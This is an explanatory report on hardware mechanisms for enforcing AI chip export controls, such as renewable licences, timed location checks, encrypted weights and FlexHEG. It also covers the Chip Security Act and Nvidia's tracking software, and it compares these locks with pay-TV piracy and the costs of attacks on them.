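James Petrie tried to make such attacks impractical by repeating the check all over the chip. In his design, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of circuitry that the chip can't work without. An attacker who bypasses one block with an ion beam still has to bypass the others. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, including the circuit that verifies signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or less than 0.5%.

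Ansari thinks this budget is too tight. Smart cards and payment terminals use a lot of circuitry to hide their power consumption and detect disturbances, and Petrie's blocks would need similar protection. The blocks also couldn't be enclosed in one hardened area, because they would be spread across the chip.

A thief who stole the signing key could license every chip of that design, and a government that held it could shut down another country's data centres by refusing to renew their licences. Petrie and colleagues suggested requiring approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or worked out what should happen when one of the governments doesn't respond.

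### Location checks by timed replies

A location check can reveal where a chip is, which a licence doesn't. It works because no signal travels faster than light, and it requires a private key in each chip and trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
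3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. It converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so a reply after t milliseconds must come from within 150 × t km. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there can't answer in less than 17 milliseconds. With several servers, each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

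A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but he can't make it seem closer unless he extracts its key. A computer left in Singapore to answer for the missing chip would otherwise have to forward the number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the reply. If he has extracted the key, the computer can answer by itself, and the check no longer shows where the chip is.

Honest operators can also fail the check, because signals in ordinary networks travel slower than light in a vacuum and signing takes time. A signature that takes 2 milliseconds adds 300 km to the apparent distance. The server can subtract the usual signing time, but must then assume that nobody can sign faster.

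According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that timed checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not reliably from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. The checks also don't show who is using a chip, so the Singapore operator could keep all 1,000 chips in place and rent them over the internet to a Chinese company.

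Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari considers the most detailed, estimated that the method would need only several dozen landmark servers, which would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. They also described "region locking", which disables a chip whose location can't be verified. In practice this would combine the first two designs, since the licensing authority could require a recent location check before renewing a licence.

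### Model weights encrypted to named chips

A government or an AI company may care more about a particular model than about the chips. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only chips it has approved can use them.

This depends on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. Let E(k, x) again stand for x encrypted under key k, and let W be a random key for the model:

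1. The developer encrypts the weights once, as E(W, weights), and gives the operator the file.
2. It sends each chip a new random number.
3. The chip creates a temporary public key, T. With its permanent private key it signs T, the random number and a digital fingerprint of its software, and sends them all to the developer.
4. The developer checks that the chip is on the list, that the manufacturer certified its key, and that the fingerprint matches approved software.
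5. It replies with E(T, W). The chip recovers W, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

The operator needs one copy of the large file and 1,000 small messages, much as pay-TV subscribers share one encrypted broadcast. A thief who copies the file from the operator's disks gets nothing useful. The developer has to trust that the manufacturer won't certify fake chips and that the approved software has no flaw that lets someone read out the weights. If the weights leak from a single chip, anyone can run them on any hardware.

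A large model doesn't fit on one chip. A trillion one-byte weights take up a terabyte, and the original H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the developer would need at least 13 of them. The chips constantly exchange data while the model runs, so the connections between them must be encrypted too. O'Gara and colleagues discuss such encrypted connections, which could also limit how many chips an operator can connect.

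This design controls only models whose developers choose to encrypt them, so the Singapore operator could still train his own model on the same chips.

### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

Petrie and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it, and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data must pass through the guarantee processor, so it can check them against rules that the parties agree on and can later change.

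1. The parties agree on a rule, such as a limit on the computation that goes into training one model, and sign it.
2. The guarantee processor checks their signatures and installs the rule. It should also reject older versions, or the operator could go back to a looser one.
3. As the chip works, the guarantee processor counts its operations and records fingerprints of the data it uses.
4. If the work would break the rule, the guarantee processor blocks it. Otherwise it signs a record that an inspector can check.
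5. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of its keys and can blow tiny fuses that disable the chip permanently.

The guarantee processors also have to combine their counts, because each chip does only a small part of a large training run. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. About 3,900 H100s running at full speed could reach that total in 30 days, but the count for each chip would be only 2.6 × 10²¹. The design therefore includes a way to add up the records without counting the same work twice.

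In principle, signed records could also prove that something did not happen. If an operator accounts for everything its chips did in a month, an inspector can conclude that the chips weren't secretly used to train another model.

A single enclosure is easier to harden than Petrie's thousands of separate blocks, but an attacker then has only one barrier to defeat. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to be less secure and say that strong physical protection could take several years. They have also dropped their original idea of fully automatic compliance checks on the chip, partly because countries would see these as violating their sovereignty.

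| Design | Secret keys | Who must be trusted | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence | The authority's signing key | The authority | How long a chip works at full speed |
| Timed location check | One private key per chip | The manufacturer and the operators of the landmark servers | Nothing by itself; it reports roughly where a chip is |
| Encrypted weights | One private key per chip, and the model key | The developer, the manufacturer and the authors of the approved software | Which chips can run a particular model |
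| FlexHEG | One private key per device, and the rule-makers' signing keys | The manufacturer and enough of the rule-makers | Whatever the current rules cover |

### What current chips already contain

Some of these parts are already on the market. Cloud companies wanted to run customers' confidential work on rented machines without being able to see it, so chip makers built trusted execution environments, which isolate a program and its data even from the owner of the hardware. Ansari, drawing on RAND, lists what the H100 has for this purpose:

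- The manufacturer burns unique keys into each GPU.
- The chip checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries a valid signature before it starts.
- It produces signed attestation reports, which a trusted environment on the server's main processor verifies.

Memory encryption is only partly in place. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt their main memory. The H100 encrypts data travelling between it and the server's processor, but it protects the memory inside its own package by isolating it rather than encrypting it.

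The H100 also counts its operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power use. A licence could in theory limit these counts. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined owner.

The earlier work that Ansari cites found that confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs did not yet cover jobs that use several GPUs, and that Nvidia had suggested it would add multi-GPU support in the next generation. Without that support, attestation can cover a test on one chip but not a full training run.

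A larger problem is that these features protect a cloud customer's data from other users and the cloud company's software, whereas under export controls the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart. RAND warned that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access could defeat the attestation hardware in current server processors. Several earlier attacks on SGX, Intel's older protected environment, needed only software or a disturbed power supply.

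### What is ready and what is not

Ansari's scale has four grades. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" means that engineers know how to build it but still have work to do. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear way to get there. The ratings that bear on the four designs are:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
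|---|---|
| Timed location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in hardware with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Attestation with existing commercial parts | Near-term |
| Attestation that can resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Renewable licences and off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties' keys | Speculative |

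Everything Ansari rates as currently deployable works without a new chip. Governments can inspect data centres, control exports, monitor power use and study trade data, and cloud companies can refuse customers. Ansari doesn't separately rate encrypting model weights so that only named chips can decrypt them. That would depend on attestation of what software a chip is running, which requires R&D when it has to meet a government's standard of proof.

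Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than tests, and chose the more cautious source where sources disagreed. The ratings therefore reflect what people outside the chip companies can confirm. A manufacturer may be further ahead than it has said, as seems to have happened with location checks.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering of computation, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the firms had started when Ansari published in April 2026, the chips would come into widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because the plan relies on a few companies (mainly TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel) making all the most advanced chips, and China is investing heavily in its own.

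Start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion weights on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but this way of training weakens proposals that depend on limiting the connections between chips.

How secure a mechanism has to be depends on who attacks it. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid fees or reporting to look mainly for software flaws, which signed firmware can make harder to exploit. Well-funded groups could attack a chip by measuring its power consumption or disturbing its voltage. A state could open and rewire chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be uneconomic. Ansari is therefore more concerned that a state might insert a back door during design or manufacture. Ansari concludes that the mechanism should make cheating more expensive than compliance for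 the first two groups and ensure that a state's tampering leaves traces an inspector can find, an approach also used in nuclear inspections.

### The Chip Security Act and the export rules

In December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century.

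The Chip Security Act might not require any change to the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the department decides which kind to require. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that a "periodic" audit need not be a surprise, so a dishonest operator could prepare for it. The criticism is fair, because an operator who knew the date could bring in borrowed chips for the count.

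The industry disputed whether tracking was possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account isn't neutral, but it fits Ansari's near-term rating and what Nvidia did at the end of November 2026.

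Other rules cover gaps that location checks can't close. Faisal describes a companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100, for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department was already acting on its own. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported an interim rule on 16 November. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes new rules on remote access to GPU servers that particularly affect Malaysia and Singapore.

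### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can verify where its chips are. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for data centres to monitor the health of their GPUs. The customer installs a program that collects data from the chips. Nvidia says the service also checks the integrity of the chips' firmware.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed into Commerce Department audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen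 Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number smugglers are thought to have moved in two years. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Only Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, support the signed reports, which excludes the many older chips in use. The software also only reports, so if 50 of the Singapore operator's chips stop responding, Nvidia or an auditor can ask where they went, but the missing chips will keep working.

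### Kill switches and back doors

Nvidia wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It pointed out that they also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where a remote shutdown could endanger people. When news came out of its software for verifying the location of GPUs, Nvidia repeated to Reuters that "there is no kill switch", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

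Part of this argument does not apply to the licensing proposals. Nvidia objected to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but the buyer of a licensed chip would know from the start that the licence needs renewing. A government could also require licences only for data-centre chips and exempt those in scanners. But Nvidia is right that any built-in way to stop a chip is a target for attackers, and that a stolen signing key or a flaw in the licence check could affect every chip of that design. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers will be reluctant to build on chips that Washington can switch off.

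China had raised that fear shortly before. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip Nvidia made to sell in China under American export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's chief security officer denied the back door existed and cited the Clipper chip, a failed American plan from the 1990s for encryption hardware with built-in government access.

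A buyer has no practical way to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden command, so a denial can't settle the matter. Partly for this reason, Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that anyone can examine how it enforces the rules. Chinese engineers could study the published design, but they would still have to open a sample of the finished chips to check whether the factory had followed it.

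## Which pay-TV lessons apply to AI chips, and which do not

Few published works compare limits on AI chips with earlier locks on consumer devices. Rohlf (2024) wrote in a blog post that proposals for such limits are "conceptually very similar" to digital rights management, the family of locks on films, music and games that includes pay-TV encryption. Ansari used experience with smart cards and payment terminals to judge whether Petrie's security blocks were big enough. The comparisons below with particular pay-TV systems are inferences from evidence about those systems and about AI chips, unless attributed to a named author.

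### A missing key and a gate

A pay-TV receiver can't show the picture without the current control word, the number that unscrambles the picture. Even if the owner replaces all the receiver's software and removes every check, he still needs a new control word from outside the receiver every few seconds.

An AI chip that needs a licence to run already contains everything it needs to compute. The licence check only lets the work continue or stops it. An owner who makes the chip skip the check, or makes the check pass when it should fail, may never need a licence again.

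Pay-TV systems also used gates, or checks that decide whether to allow access, and these worked poorly. The card compared a subscriber's rights with the conditions for viewing, and pirates reprogrammed cards to ignore the result. DigiCipher 2 relied on a similar check, so Gerlinsky could open all of a provider's channels with a subscription to one.

Because pay-TV receivers need the current service key to decrypt channels, the operator can also recover from a leak by replacing the key. The thief then has to steal the new one. A licensing authority for AI chips can change its signing key too, but this has no effect on a chip that no longer checks signatures.

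But the gate avoids some of pay-TV's worst problems. As Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a chip that checks licences with a public key has no secret for an attacker to extract. Each licence also works in only one chip, so licensed chips are not exposed to anything like control word sharing, which was possible because the same control word worked in every home watching the channel.

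Encrypting a model's weights is closer to pay-TV. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should leave a device only when encrypted so that only particular other devices can decrypt it. Someone who removed every check from an unapproved chip still couldn't use it to decrypt the weights.

Model weights have to stay secret much longer than a control word, though. Live sport loses its value rapidly after the event, as The Broadcast Bridge's *TV Piracy Update 2025* notes, but a leaked model stays useful until better ones replace it. Changing the key after a leak doesn't help, because the thieves already have the weights.

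| | Pay-TV receiver | Chip with a licence | Chip running encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner lacks | The current control word | Nothing | The model key |
| What an attacker must do | Get a new control word every few seconds | Defeat the check in each chip | Get the key or the weights once |
| Who can use the result | Everyone watching the channel | The owner of that chip | Anyone with enough computing power |
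| How the defender recovers | Changes the keys | Repairs or replaces the chip | Can't, for that model |

### Chips that need a secret to compute

Designers could try to replace a permission check with a secret key that the chip needs to compute correctly, a technique called logic locking. *Exploiting the Lock* (2024) explains that the designer adds small circuits, each controlled by one bit of the key, to some of the chip's wires. A wrong bit can flip the signal on its wire, so a chip with the wrong key gives wrong answers. The first commercial processor of this kind, the MiG-V, has a 1,024-bit key. Logic locking can also create a new weakness, and the paper describes how an attacker can use it to extract secret data.

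*LLA* (2025) applies the idea to AI models. After training, the developer alters some of the model's weights to match a secret key. A chip with the key corrects the affected results as they leave its main multiplication circuit. The model runs badly on chips that lack the key.

Both designs use a long-lasting key, so a thief who extracts it doesn't need another. To imitate pay-TV, an authority would have to send each chip a new secret every day. That may not help much, because a broadcaster always has new pictures to encrypt, while a chip's circuits do the same job every day.

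Suppose a chip routes its data correctly only when an internal setting is 42. On Monday the authority sends 59, and the chip subtracts its secret number for the day, 17. On Tuesday the authority sends 27, and the chip subtracts 85 and adds 100 because the result is negative, which again gives 42. An attacker who can read the 42 inside the chip and force the wires to that setting no longer needs the authority. A pay-TV pirate who stole a control word of 42 could use it for only a few seconds. Changing the secret number daily could still make the chip harder to attack, especially if every chip had a different setting, but a stolen setting wouldn't expire as a control word does.

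Petrie's alternative is to build thousands of gates and make each one part of a circuit the chip needs. An attacker might run his work through paths that no security block controls, so Petrie wants auditors to check the layout for them. If he cuts into the chip with an ion beam instead, he has to make thousands of successful edits. If each edit works 99.9% of the time and a failure ruins the chip, he would complete 10,000 edits on only about one chip in 22,000.

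This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat every block separately. If all the blocks verify licences with the same circuit, one flaw in that circuit could let him unlock them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different ciphers and some that use none.

### A different key in every chip

With VideoCrypt, the secrets in one card worked for every decoder on the channel, so later systems gave each device its own keys. Unique keys should protect AI chips better than they protected pay-TV. In pay-TV, the control word that descrambled the broadcast had to be the same for everyone, so one opened card could still supply it to thousands of viewers. Computing power can't be copied this way, so a smuggler who unlocks one H100 gains the use of only that chip.

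Location checks and encrypted weights both depend on identifying individual chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that basic serial numbers would not withstand an adversary, and estimates that a secure identity, such as a private key, could be ready in one to three years. Hobbyists had shown the weakness of serial numbers on Sky's system, where they opened premium channels by typing in the number of the paired box.

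*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a private key, which someone with physical access might extract. In small tests, the method identified up to 100% of GPUs correctly. For export controls, that accuracy matters less than whether a smuggler could program another machine to imitate a missing chip's fingerprint.

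If the manufacturer keeps a copy of every chip's private key, thieves could steal all the keys at once, just as they could steal a chip maker's list of root keys. Roelse's remedy, in which each chip generates its own private key and nobody keeps a copy, should work for AI chips too. Petrie's main design needs no such list, but one of his backup designs does, because each block shares a 256-bit secret with the authority. If a million chips had 1,000 such blocks each, the authority would have to guard 32 gigabytes of keys.

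The authority's signing key is still a single secret that can unlock many chips. Petrie suggests using different signing keys for different batches. If the authority divided a million chips into 100 equal batches, each with its own key, a thief with one key could unlock 10,000 of them.

### Fixed circuits and programmable ones

The STMicroelectronics chips failed because software could use their keys in ways the designers hadn't intended. A simple licence check can avoid this. In Petrie's design, the check is a fixed circuit with the public key built into the wiring.

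FlexHEG is harder to secure because its guarantee processor is programmable. Petrie and colleagues want governments to be able to change the rules as AI develops, which a fixed circuit wouldn't allow. Rohlf notes that the protected environments in existing chips often have the same kinds of software flaws as ordinary operating systems and applications.

The best response is to divide the work between a fixed circuit, which could hold the keys and verify signatures, and a programmable part, which would apply the rules but be unable to read the keys. Petrie and colleagues similarly separate the tamper sensors from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. This division would prevent a repeat of the Polish attack, but a mistake in the program could still cause the programmable part to miscount a training run.

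Chip makers also have less reason to pay for good security than pay-TV operators did. An operator lost subscribers when pirates broke its system, but Nvidia has already been paid for a chip that a smuggler resells, although it risks penalties and stricter rules. A security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said it was "very difficult" to convince hardware companies that they might have to give up some performance for security. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed giving chip makers easier access to export markets if they built in specified security features.

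### Short licences

Pay-TV operators could not replace service keys very often because they had to send millions of separate messages over a satellite. Data centres have far more capacity. Suppose every chip has 10,000 security blocks, and each block sends a 128-bit random number and receives a 512-bit signature once a day. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, this traffic would average only about 7 megabits per second.

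Shorter licences reduce how much computation a thief can do on stolen chips. If someone steals 1,000 H100s just after the authority has renewed their licences for 30 days, they can do up to 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the EU's threshold for extra duties. With one-day licences, they can do less than 1% of the threshold.

A licence that expires on a fixed date needs a clock that the owner can't set back. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design for existing chips that avoids this problem by limiting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, instead of days. But an owner could then save up licences and keep using them after the authority had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie would therefore require proof that the chip has used its old licences before it gets more.

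The chip also has to record which licences it has used, in memory that nobody can reset. Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. With 100 bits, and one bit per licence, a chip in use for five years could get a new licence only every 18 days.

In Petrie's later design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. This would help against smuggling, because a chip unplugged in Singapore would arrive in Shenzhen with no allowance. But honest operators would need new licences after every power cut, when their internet connection might also be down.

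Pay-TV operators didn't have to worry much about offline customers, because the same satellite signal carried both the keys and the picture. AI chips can work without any connection, and some developers want to keep the chips off the internet to protect their models. A storage device could carry licences to such a site, but a timed location check needs a live connection because the reply has to arrive within milliseconds.

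If the authority's servers fail, properly working chips could stop. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours restricting a chip that misses its deadline instead of shutting it down immediately. Either choice also lets a thief get more use out of a stolen chip.

Even rare errors would matter in a large data centre. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, a site with 100,000 chips would have about ten failures in each round of renewals, and a training run that used all the chips might have to pause. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about false alarms from tamper sensors. When Premiere changed its keys more often, its paying customers had weeks of interrupted pictures. A company with an expensive training run would probably be less willing to tolerate interruptions.

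A short-lived licence doesn't affect a chip owner who has bypassed the licence check, just as a new service key didn't stop a cloned card that could decrypt it.

### Repair when nobody can post a card

Pay-TV operators recovered from the worst breaks by mailing every subscriber a new card, at a cost of a few dollars each. AI chips have no such card to replace. Neither do cardless pay-TV receivers, and Nagra (2016) listed "unrecoverable chipset security breaches" among the threats to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing 4 million cards at Nagra's price of $5 each would have cost $20 million.

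The manufacturer can repair a firmware flaw with an update, but the chips' owners may not want it, and Rohlf expects this to make the repair harder than ordinary patching. DirecTV's pirates made their cards read-only to block its updates. An AI chip that accepts any firmware version above a recorded minimum has a similar weakness, as Petrie notes, because an owner who knows of a flaw in one version can keep that version indefinitely.

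Petrie and colleagues propose making the chip stop working unless it gets new firmware regularly, for example every three months. CNAS also wants a security module to block chips whose firmware is out of date. This should work against owners who merely refuse updates, but it fails if the flaw also lets an owner switch off the deadline.

Flaws in the silicon can't be repaired this way, as NC+ found. The authority could stop renewing licences for every chip of the faulty design, but this would mainly punish honest owners. For a similar reason, Microsoft was unwilling to revoke the certificate of a single receiver model. A government would probably be even more reluctant to switch off chips worth billions of dollars.

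The closest equivalent to a replaceable card would be a separate device that monitors the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues for separate verification hardware because improving security would not require chip makers to redesign or delay the AI chip. An inspector could replace a faulty monitor for much less than the price of the chips. But the owner might disconnect the chips from the monitor and use them elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues describe a possible defence, in which components compare identifiers and will not work in new combinations. As with pay-TV pairing, this defence would be weak if it relied only on a number that the owner could copy.

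AI chips have one advantage over pay-TV receivers because companies replace them sooner. O'Gara and colleagues assume a useful life of about three years, compared with up to 15 for a receiver, and expect each new generation to fix the flaws found in the last. A lock that took attackers two years to break would therefore protect a chip for most of its life. NDS's cards apparently went about four years without a clone, so two years may be achievable. But people who can't buy new chips legally will probably keep old ones longer.

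### What it costs to unlock 10,000 chips

Rohlf argues that a limit is useful only if attackers have to pay again for every chip they unlock. If a physical attack cost $5,000 per chip in laboratory time and skilled work, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $50 million, a sixth of the $300 million needed to buy them at $30,000 each.

Now suppose an attacker spends $5 million finding a software flaw that works on every chip of the design, and then $10 on each chip to use it. These figures are assumptions chosen to show the effect of scale:

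| Chips unlocked | Purchase price | Physical attack | Software class break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | $500,000 (17% of the price) | $5 million (167%) |
| 10,000 | $300 million | $50 million (17%) | $5.1 million (1.7%) |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | $500 million (17%) | $6 million (0.2%) |

For large numbers of chips, the software attack is so cheap that the lock hardly matters. Designers should therefore put more effort into preventing class breaks, in which one attack works on every chip of the same design, than into making a single chip extremely hard to open, which is the opposite of what STMicroelectronics chose.

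An attack that cost $5,000 per chip wouldn't deter many buyers. The same cost per device would have ended pay-TV piracy, because a viewer who saved $20 a month would have needed more than 20 years to recover it. For someone smuggling a $30,000 chip, it adds about 17% to the price. Having to attack each device separately protected pay-TV well partly because each device was worth little to the attacker.

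Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. This is true only if the attack costs much more than $5,000 a chip. Petrie wants to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The attack would have to cost $100,000 a chip to use up that budget on 10,000 chips.

Broken chips and delays could raise the cost considerably. If the attack destroyed one chip in five, the attacker would have to buy and work on 12,500 chips to get 10,000 working ones. The 2,500 extra chips would cost $75 million and the laboratory work $62.5 million, for a total of $137.5 million. If each chip took a day and the laboratory had ten workstations, the job would take 1,250 days, or about 3.4 years, which is longer than the chips' expected useful life of about three years. Tamper sensors that destroy the chip may therefore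 be valuable for the cost and delay they add, as well as for protecting keys.

Nobody has published a tested price for such an attack on an AI chip with these protections, because no such chip exists yet. O'Gara and colleagues report that microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper, but that smaller circuits and more layers of wiring can make security features harder to reach.

### Pirates who had to advertise, and states that don't

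Pirates who sold cloned cards had to find customers, which let operators find them too, buy a card and take it apart. This is why Kuhn advised operators to watch the pirate market continuously. A government or company that unlocks its own AI chips doesn't need to sell anything, so it can keep the method secret for years, and defenders may never get a sample.

The absence of known breaches is weaker evidence of security for AI chips than it was for pay-TV cards. When nobody advertised a VideoGuard clone, that was some evidence that nobody had made one for sale. But a state may have unlocked thousands of AI chips for its own use without offering any for sale. Licensing authorities would therefore have to pay researchers to attack the chips instead of waiting for pirates to reveal the flaws. CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips.

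The attackers may also be much richer than those in pay-TV. Jung Kwak offered $250,000 for the contents of a Nagravision 3 card, while the secret project that Petrie uses as a test case has $1 billion. Some buyers may not need to break any lock to get chips on a large scale. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC.

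Attackers can be companies as well as hostile states. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The minimally adversarial setting includes companies that would spend little on an attack and don't want to be caught. Covert attackers spend much more but still want to hide the attack, so a seal that reveals tampering may deter them if inspectors can visit. Open attackers don't care who finds out, so only protection that withstands the attack will stop them.

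Pay-TV is the best guide to the middle case, an attacker such as a reseller in Singapore. Like pay-TV pirates, the reseller might spend a lot of money and risk prison if caught. Pay-TV provides little evidence about a government that opens its own chips in its own laboratories.

### Inspecting data centres

AI chips are much easier to check than pay-TV receivers were. An operator with 10 million subscribers couldn't visit their homes to inspect the receivers, and satellite receivers sent no data back. Large numbers of AI chips are housed together in data centres, which number in the thousands rather than the millions, and most of the chips can respond to queries over a network.

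Suppose 50 of the Singapore operator's 1,000 chips have gone to Shenzhen. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random from the register, has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector doesn't have to trust the owner's software, but each chip needs an identity that the owner can't copy onto a replacement.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown's CSET in September 2026, recommends a central system of timed location checks, with physical inspections when results are suspicious. It also recommends that an independent organisation run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It thinks the system would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

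*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that an owner could fairly easily disable simple location signals or route them through another network. This is less of a problem for checks that time a chip's reply, because a detour makes the chip seem farther away and a missing reply gives inspectors a reason to visit. Pay-TV operators could not treat a missing reply as a warning sign, because none of their receivers sent replies.

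All this depends on inspectors gaining access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says licence conditions for Nvidia's H200 chips are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. As drafted, the Chip Security Act would also let companies attest to their chips' location instead of accepting inspections or timed checks, according to Newsroom America, and smugglers would presumably choose to attest.

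### Where buyers would go instead

Pay-TV pirates moved from cloning cards to sharing control words, and then to restreaming. Each time, they found another way to deliver the channels without breaking the protection that had stopped them.

People who can't use a locked AI chip can instead rent chips abroad, which a location check doesn't reveal. But renting leaves them in a weaker position than restreaming left a pirate's customers, because the cloud company keeps the chips, can identify who pays for them, and can cut a customer off. If a lock leads buyers to switch from smuggled chips to rented ones, governments that regulate the cloud companies gain some control.

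Unrestricted chips are a bigger problem. Rohlf warns that limits give no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has them, because an adversary will choose one that doesn't. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that chips without governance features will make up a significant share of the world's computing power for a long time, even if all new chips have them. Gaming cards are another source of unrestricted chips, and O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt them for use in AI data centres.

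If pirates switched from DirecTV to Dish, Dish bore most of the loss, so DirecTV still benefited from securing its own service. A government that wants to limit dangerous AI development benefits much less from restrictions built into chips if buyers can find equally good chips elsewhere.

Strict limits could also encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, which Nvidia fears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively or require buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well. Pay-TV operators had less reason to fear losing customers this way, because a viewer who disliked the box couldn't get the same exclusive football match by buying another manufacturer's box.

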